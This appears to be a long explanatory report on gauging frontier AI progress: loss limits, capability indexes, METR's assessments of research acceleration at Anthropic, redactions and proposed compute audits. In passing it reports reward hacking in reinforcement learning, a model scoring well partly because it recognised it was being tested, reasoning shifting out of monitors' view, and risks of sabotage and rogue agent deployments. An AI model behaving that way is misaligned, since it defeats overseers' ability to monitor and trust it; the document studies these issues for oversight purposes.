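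Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI but 173 on Epoch AI's index, according to a user in a forum discussion started by Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*. The gap of 6.4 points is nearly five months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI has estimated for the leading models. The user suggests that Anthropic may weight the benchmarks differently. Test settings could also contribute, since Anthropic runs Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. This favours Claude in AECI comparisons between the two companies. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, and with different settings the order might change.

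Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable. Kaplan used them to show that models with nearly the same loss can have very different abilities:

| Model | Loss on the developer's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
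| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Large-scale reinforcement learning barely changed the loss of OpenAI's o1 and o3 compared with GPT-4o, but it raised their AECI scores by up to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Newer Claude models show a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4).

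Loss and capability can also change at different speeds. The ECI did not accelerate in 2026 as much as OpenAI's loss did. METR's hypothesis is that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

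Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. They could do this without harming the finished product, for example by changing how pretraining ends, adding another training objective, or leaving the test text in a different format from the training data. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a bad figure does the company almost no harm. To get a bad score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Companies normally want to exaggerate how well their models perform, but an auditor of loss would have to check whether they were understating it.

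Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million instead of one-half. Each of those tokens adds 13.1 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by 13.1 ÷ 200, or 0.066, to 0.766. That is slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, although the model predicts the other 199 tokens in every 200 as well as before.

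To catch this, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability returns. They admit that the boundary may be unclear, because a company might have good technical reasons to switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, and this could raise the model's loss.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated test for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. Four models that went through post-training together scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet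 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2), so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it covers only four models from one company, on a test the company ran itself. Kaplan calls the result preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. Falling loss may also make models harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate.

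### A test on models that anyone can download

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat these measurements, but anyone with enough computing power can measure the loss of a downloadable model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses downloadable models to estimate how much capability improves when loss stays the same.

Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All had a public ECI score and a downloadable base model, meaning the version from before post-training. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on web pages, code and other text, all from after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a straight-line formula:

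ECI = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The rate at which the ECI rises when loss stays fixed, c, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group were improving by 13.3 points a year, so c was 52% of their rate (95% interval 35% to 75%). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

If the result holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A company held at one loss value would still gain about 14 points over two years, compared with 27 at the full rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for those models. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training, and might then improve faster than 6.9 points a year. The sample is also small. The 52% estimate stayed within the error range of every minor variation in the analysis, but larger changes,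 such as using models from only one developer, could move it more.

Critics had objected that OpenAI measured the loss in its curve only on code, which newer models see more of in training. In Ivanov's study of open models, the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the main result. That makes the objection less worrying, but Ivanov didn't test the code OpenAI used. Ivanov published the analysis code and offers the exact test texts on request, so others can repeat the whole study, which they can't do with either company's curve.

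### Anthropic's figures on code and research speed

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up the company's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

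The article gives two baselines for the eightfold increase. Its introduction compares current output with the average for 2021 to 2025, while a later passage compares it with 2024. Output was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the average for the longer period should be higher than the 2024 figure, and the two comparisons can't both be exact. The difference may be only rounding, but outsiders don't have the underlying counts they would need to check.

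Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, and a survey can't correct for that.

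Neither number measures how much faster research goes. Suppose a project at Aldine takes ten weeks: three writing code, three waiting for training runs, and four choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 7.4 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If AI makes everything except the training runs four times as fast, it takes 4.75 weeks, a speed-up of 2.1 times. Researchers could raise their total output further by running several projects at once while they wait, if the company had enough chips.

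Anthropic's own tests suggest that the gains vary a lot by type of work. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up was about three times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked several models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice could be improved, so the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

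People disagree about what such results imply. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small steps, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now good at this work. The company expects the gains to compound even if people continue to set the direction. It also discusses the objection that choosing the right problems may matter most, in which case faster coding would add little.

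If AI were speeding up Anthropic's research, its models should have begun to improve faster, and Epoch AI's public index shows that they did. In a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the user nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in late 2025. This partly confirms the company's account without using its private data. But nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents were the cause, because OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it and reasoning models had just appeared. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

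The index can't separate the two explanations, since both predict a steeper line. Records of how long similar projects took before and after the agents arrived would be better evidence, but those records are inside the company. METR examined non-public evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a snapshot of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. It plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company to monitor these figures.

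### What a shared hidden test would fix

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every leading company's models. If the third party ran Aldine's and Brill's identical models on the same text, both would have the same loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of different tokenizers. The curves would then share a scale, without any assumptions about how one company's code relates to another's.

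Running OpenAI's older models on the shared text would also show whether the bend in its curve appears outside its own codebase. A large test set would make small differences more reliable, such as the 0.002 gap between GPT-4o and o3, which could easily be chance on a short text.

The test text would have to stay hidden, because a company that had it could train on it to get a lower loss, or train its model to do badly on it to stay outside a limit. Using newly written text would also prevent models from having seen it by accident. The testers would need the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to each token, but companies normally sell access only to the model after post-training. The testers would have to run the test inside the company or send the text there, and replace the text if it might have leaked. Running at least one old checkpoint on both the old and new text would keep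 results on the same scale.

The same body could run a hidden set of capability tests on the finished models, with the same settings for every company. This would remove the advantage Claude gets on the AECI from its internal configuration and would measure the gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure. For the loss test, a company could still hand over a checkpoint it had deliberately made worse at prediction, so the testers would also need to confirm that it built its product from that checkpoint.

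## What outside assessors found when companies let them in

A neutral tester with a hidden dataset would still need the companies' permission to test their unreleased models. METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, has had various kinds of inside access since at least 2025. Its assessments help show what public evidence misses, because METR could compare a company's private records with what the company had published. In the most recent assessment, dated 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

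### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

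METR took no payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

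*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so the scores it saw for them were Anthropic's own measurements. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and its assessment does not verify that division.

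METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

### How much faster the index rose

For the benchmark part of its case, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), gives the current trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

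The table shows how far the estimate moves with the method, using the figures in Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

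The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. It also assumes a particular distribution of difficulty across the test tasks. That assumption affects how much improvement a rise from 90% to 98% on a test represents, and METR notes that Anthropic's models are increasingly close to the top of its benchmarks. Changing the assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

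At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration. The index alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that progress has doubled. METR also based its judgement on the other things it saw, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress. If the old rate was about 21 points a year instead of 15, the acceleration would be 1.4 on Anthropic's models too. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and the 1.9 could still be correct. Published scores can't easily show which explanation is right, because a model tuned to benchmarks can score the same as a more capable one.

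The unreleased models made the clearest difference to the analysis. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. He thinks they also rule out the possibility, left open by the public models alone, that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. On METR's published graph, dprkay tried fitting a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, which matched the points quite well with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Even allowing for a jump, this fit shows some acceleration afterward, though less than METR's headline figure.

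### Training compute and the contribution of AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Suppose Aldine, the hypothetical company, quadruples its training compute every year and its index rises by 15 points a year. If the index begins to rise by 29 points a year while compute still quadruples, something other than faster compute growth must account for the additional 14.

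Outsiders could hardly have established this from Anthropic's total spending on compute. METR saw training compute broken down by type of training.

However, the finding is about growth and doesn't confirm any total. If all of Anthropic's training totals were really twice what its records show, the growth rate would be the same. The finding therefore neither supports nor contradicts McCandlish's statement that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

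METR is much less certain about what did cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in speed, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

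The 80% also affects what "twice as fast" means. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Two readers of the same assessment could disagree about whether AI had doubled the speed of research because one compared the present with the past and the other compared it with a present without AI.

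METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR considered or how thoroughly it looked for them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

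### The public and private versions of the August report

In August, Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though, in Anthropic's words, "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought a phrase such as "roughly 2" would have informed the public better than "less than 2". Chan and Huamani quote METR's broader complaint that the public report "overall understates the level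 of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's objection is fair. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, while every estimate of this acceleration has an error of tens of per cent. "Not yet" suggests that Anthropic had measured the pace well enough to rule out a doubling, but the private text shows that it had not. Still, the public sentence matched the company's central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was lower. Of the four causes of a gap, selective reporting fits best, because the company published the estimate without saying how uncertain it was.

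The omission matters more because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the change plausibly comes from AI automating the work instead of from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous risk report. Anyone who had only the public version would have concluded that the company was still below a factor of 2, although the private version left that question open.

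In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the company had already met that threshold.

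Satellite images, re-run benchmarks and the other outside methods could not have revealed the difference between the two texts. Inside access did, but slowly, as METR's reviews appeared 113 days after 15 July, the last date the August report covered. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of its former progress in that time. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

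### Weak evidence for conclusions METR accepted

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR accepted this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the total, as negative. METR also objected that the argument itself overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is close to what METR reported nine months later.

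METR agreed with the February report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR published its original review and a second one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to refer to the first.

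Letting assessors in can also lead a company to correct its report, though readers who see only the final text won't know which claims were weaker in earlier drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would secretly undermine the company's work. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had changed its report. For a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) similarly published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions.

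The second review of the August 2026 risk report was less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company had not intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

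Some of the examples they read were missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The private version was also less favourable to the company on the pace of research, so in both cases a reader would have been wrong to assume that the withheld material resembled the published material. Two cases from a single report are too few to establish a pattern, and a company can have good reasons for withholding an example of how its monitoring failed, since the details might help someone evade it.

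### Four companies in one assessment

The reviews of Anthropic can't show whether other companies' private evidence differs from their public claims in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March. The report is about rogue deployments, in which AI agents would operate within a company but beyond its control. METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might attempt them, and whether they would have the opportunity.

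For this exercise, METR tested internal models itself and could read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This was a stronger check on capability than its November assessment, in which METR saw Anthropic's scores for unreleased models but didn't run any of them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over it.

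METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI tools at work. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a random sample of 349 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 25 for a sample of 16. A larger sample doesn't fix poor calibration, which METR also criticized in the February survey.

The pilot assessed risk and did not set out to confirm the four companies' benchmark scores or training compute. Nobody has published an equivalent of the November assessment for Google, Meta or OpenAI, so readers can't tell whether those companies' research has accelerated as much as Anthropic's, or whether their public accounts leave out as much.

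### How much the companies withheld

The terms of these assessments varied, and so did the use that companies made of them.

| Assessment | What METR examined | What a company could withhold | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Full and redacted reports, internal review, interviews | Parts of its own report | Small technical details |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, non-public evidence | Non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
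| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Any part of METR's review, or all of it | Nothing from the review |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The breadth of a company's right to redact is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review, but it asked only for small changes, such as clearer wording. In November it had a narrower right and used it heavily. However, the November team had seen the measurements behind Anthropic's research, so there was more to protect than in October, when the reviewers had seen one document.

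In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in the report. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found them small and justified. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, so readers could see which passages were incomplete. METR thought one subject was important enough to need a summary: how Anthropic had ruled out large differences in capability between certain models. Anthropic added some details to the public version.

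The redactions in November were much harder to work around. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but couldn't describe. Some redactions were difficult even to characterise without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

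Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", an explanation METR recorded without endorsing. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research and that Anthropic had a commercial interest in protecting them. The concern is serious, because if Anthropic has found methods that double the pace of research, publishing them could speed up the whole industry at a time when its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost anything it preferred to keep private, and readers can't check whether each redaction fits it.

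Redaction does less damage when the assessor can still state a conclusion. Suppose Aldine shows an assessor ten measurements, of which six suggest that research has doubled in speed and four suggest no change. If Aldine redacts the four, all the published measurements suggest a doubling, but the assessor can still report that the evidence was mixed. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another assessor with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't judge how likely that is.

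This protection fails if Aldine never shows the assessor the four measurements. METR depended on Anthropic for its data, an explanation of what the data meant and access to the people it interviewed. Fifteen interviews make crude deception risky, because an interviewee might contradict the records, but they would do less to expose a dataset that left out an inconvenient experiment. In 2025, METR tried to reduce this problem by using a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm the assumptions METR's review most depended on, and to say whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over the report. Such answers put the company on record, but METR was unable to publish Anthropic's responses.

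METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to be gentle even without payment. Its record gives some reassurance, since it said publicly that one Anthropic report lacked adequate support and that another understated the acceleration. A faster pace could please Anthropic's investors shortly before a share sale, but it also brought the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, so it is hard to say whether a biased selection of data would have overstated or understated the pace.

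### What readers without access gained

Before November, the public could already see signs of acceleration. Anthropic's models had been improving faster on Epoch AI's index since late 2025, and the company had published its own figures on coding. METR added scores for unreleased models and a confident statement about compute that no outsider could have made. It also revealed that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one. Readers still can't check the central conclusion, and an assurance level (a grade for how much readers of an audit must take on trust) would have to reflect that.

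Some forecasters nevertheless changed their views. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He also regards the doubling as evidence against some economists' view that a lack of computing power for experiments would stop extra research labour from having much effect. His view on whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation changed only moderately. Mowshowitz changed his views slightly, because he already believed what the companies were saying.

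Cotra used the headline figure to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Overall progress comes from two sources, better algorithms and more training compute, and their growth rates add up:

overall progress = algorithmic progress + growth in training compute

If the overall rate of progress doubles while compute grows at the same rate as before, algorithms have to supply all of the increase. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from 2 to 4 would require algorithms to contribute 3 units, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, their contribution would have to rise to 2.5 times its earlier level.

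Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on the compute available for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of each. For progress to rise 2.5 to 3 times with no additional compute, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or about 6 to 9 times. She uses a slightly wider range of 4 to 9, then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly 10 times, which she notes is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

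The match is less impressive than it looks, because the polls were very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on the doubling. If the true acceleration was 1.4, the figure METR got when it included all developers' models, algorithmic progress would have had to rise only by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Labour would then have increased about 3 times instead of 6 to 9, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A reader can't choose between 1.4 and 2 without the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

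A month later, Anthropic made a small part of the evidence public when it published AECI scores with its loss curve. The index rose by 10.5 points in the roughly three months between its unreleased August model and its November one, while the trend on METR's graph would give about 7. This supports METR's conclusion only slightly, because the comparison uses two models, the August one scored lower than Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic measured both.

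More people could examine the rest without it being published. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full assessment and question the people who produced it, without the company having to reveal its methods to competitors.

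## Proposed audits of compute records and capability claims

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and the two agreed on new terms for each assessment. Several proposals from 2026 would make such access routine and help readers judge how far to trust the results. Some cover a company's compute records and others its benchmark scores.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They designed the scale for claims about safety and security, but it also suits many of the figures that outsiders struggle to check, because auditors at the higher levels get training logs, test results and compute records.

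| Level | What the auditor can use | Duration | Confidence in the conclusion | Ready (estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in the system tested | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute allocation records; interviews across departments | Months at least | Supported mainly by evidence the auditor gathered directly | Early to mid-2026 |
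| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model; training data; detailed compute accounts; any employee or decision | Several years, with constant monitoring | Very likely true, unless the company used sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

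At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and uses a statistical signature to check that the audited model is the one customers get. That check would have been useful with Llama 4, because the version on the public leaderboard was different from the one people could download.

The levels differ in which causes of a gap they can expose. Aldine, the hypothetical company from earlier, tested five checkpoints and published only the best score, 76. An AAL-1 auditor could test the released model and get 71 without learning why the scores differ. An AAL-2 auditor might find the other four scores in the test logs, and Brundage and colleagues list cherry-picked results among the problems this level can detect. But this auditor assumes the sampled records are representative and nobody is actively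 lying, so a false compute total backed by a false log could still pass. AAL-3 should reveal most large undisclosed training runs, and AAL-4 is meant to reveal even fairly small ones.

Brundage and colleagues judged that the best assessments up to December 2025 reached AAL-1, and they count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first to do so. METR's November 2026 assessment does not fit neatly into one level. It drew on compute records and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but METR did not repeat any of Anthropic's tests.

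The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests that "most advanced" could mean companies that produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. It treats AAL-3 and AAL-4 as research goals. Several of its authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies, so they have experience with such assessments but may also benefit from more demand for them.

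Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine a whole company instead of one model. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit is right about the most visible system but misses another that matters more. If an auditor confirmed the compute total for Aldine's standard model, for example, readers might assume the finding also covered the more heavily trained professional version. Auditors can avoid this by listing every model and training run before deciding which to examine.

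### Disclosing how a company uses its compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scheme that deals mainly with compute accounts. Under its "verified compute allocation disclosures", companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work.

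The scheme is meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

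**Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours. For a research job, it also records the person responsible, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used for training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

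Converting chips to a common unit can considerably change the share of computing power attributed to research. Suppose Aldine serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 40,000 Blackwells. Research uses 29% of the chips, but each Blackwell counts as about 2.53 H100s at Epoch AI's conversion rate. Research therefore uses the equivalent of 101,200 of 201,200 H100s, or 50% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion rates so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

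AI systems and staff classify each computing job by whether it improves capabilities. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of these. A safety project that also makes models more capable counts as capabilities work.

This definition is deliberately broad. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that it is better to count some harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything a company does, but that would discourage it from spending compute on safety or on customers. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if auditors find them too hard to apply. Misclassifying tasks that use very little compute has little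 effect on the total.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, largely avoids the need to separate safety research from capabilities research. For example, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they had to publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would be paying for work that its competitors could use for free. However, safety researchers might avoid using their company's best methods in experiments, because publishing the code would reveal those methods.

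Idle chips include spares, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. The company has to count them because every other percentage depends on whether the total includes them. If 7% of its compute is idle and 66% goes to capabilities research, that research takes 71% of the compute in use.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the allocation, the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

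Under the proposal, the reports would first go into the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and later into financial disclosures or a direct legal requirement. Its proponents expect that executives who could be punished for a false figure would have their own staff check it carefully.

**Auditing.** An independent auditor then checks the disclosure, since a company's log can't confirm its own total.

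Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with two invented allocations, one for a company under no restriction and one for a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | No restriction | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
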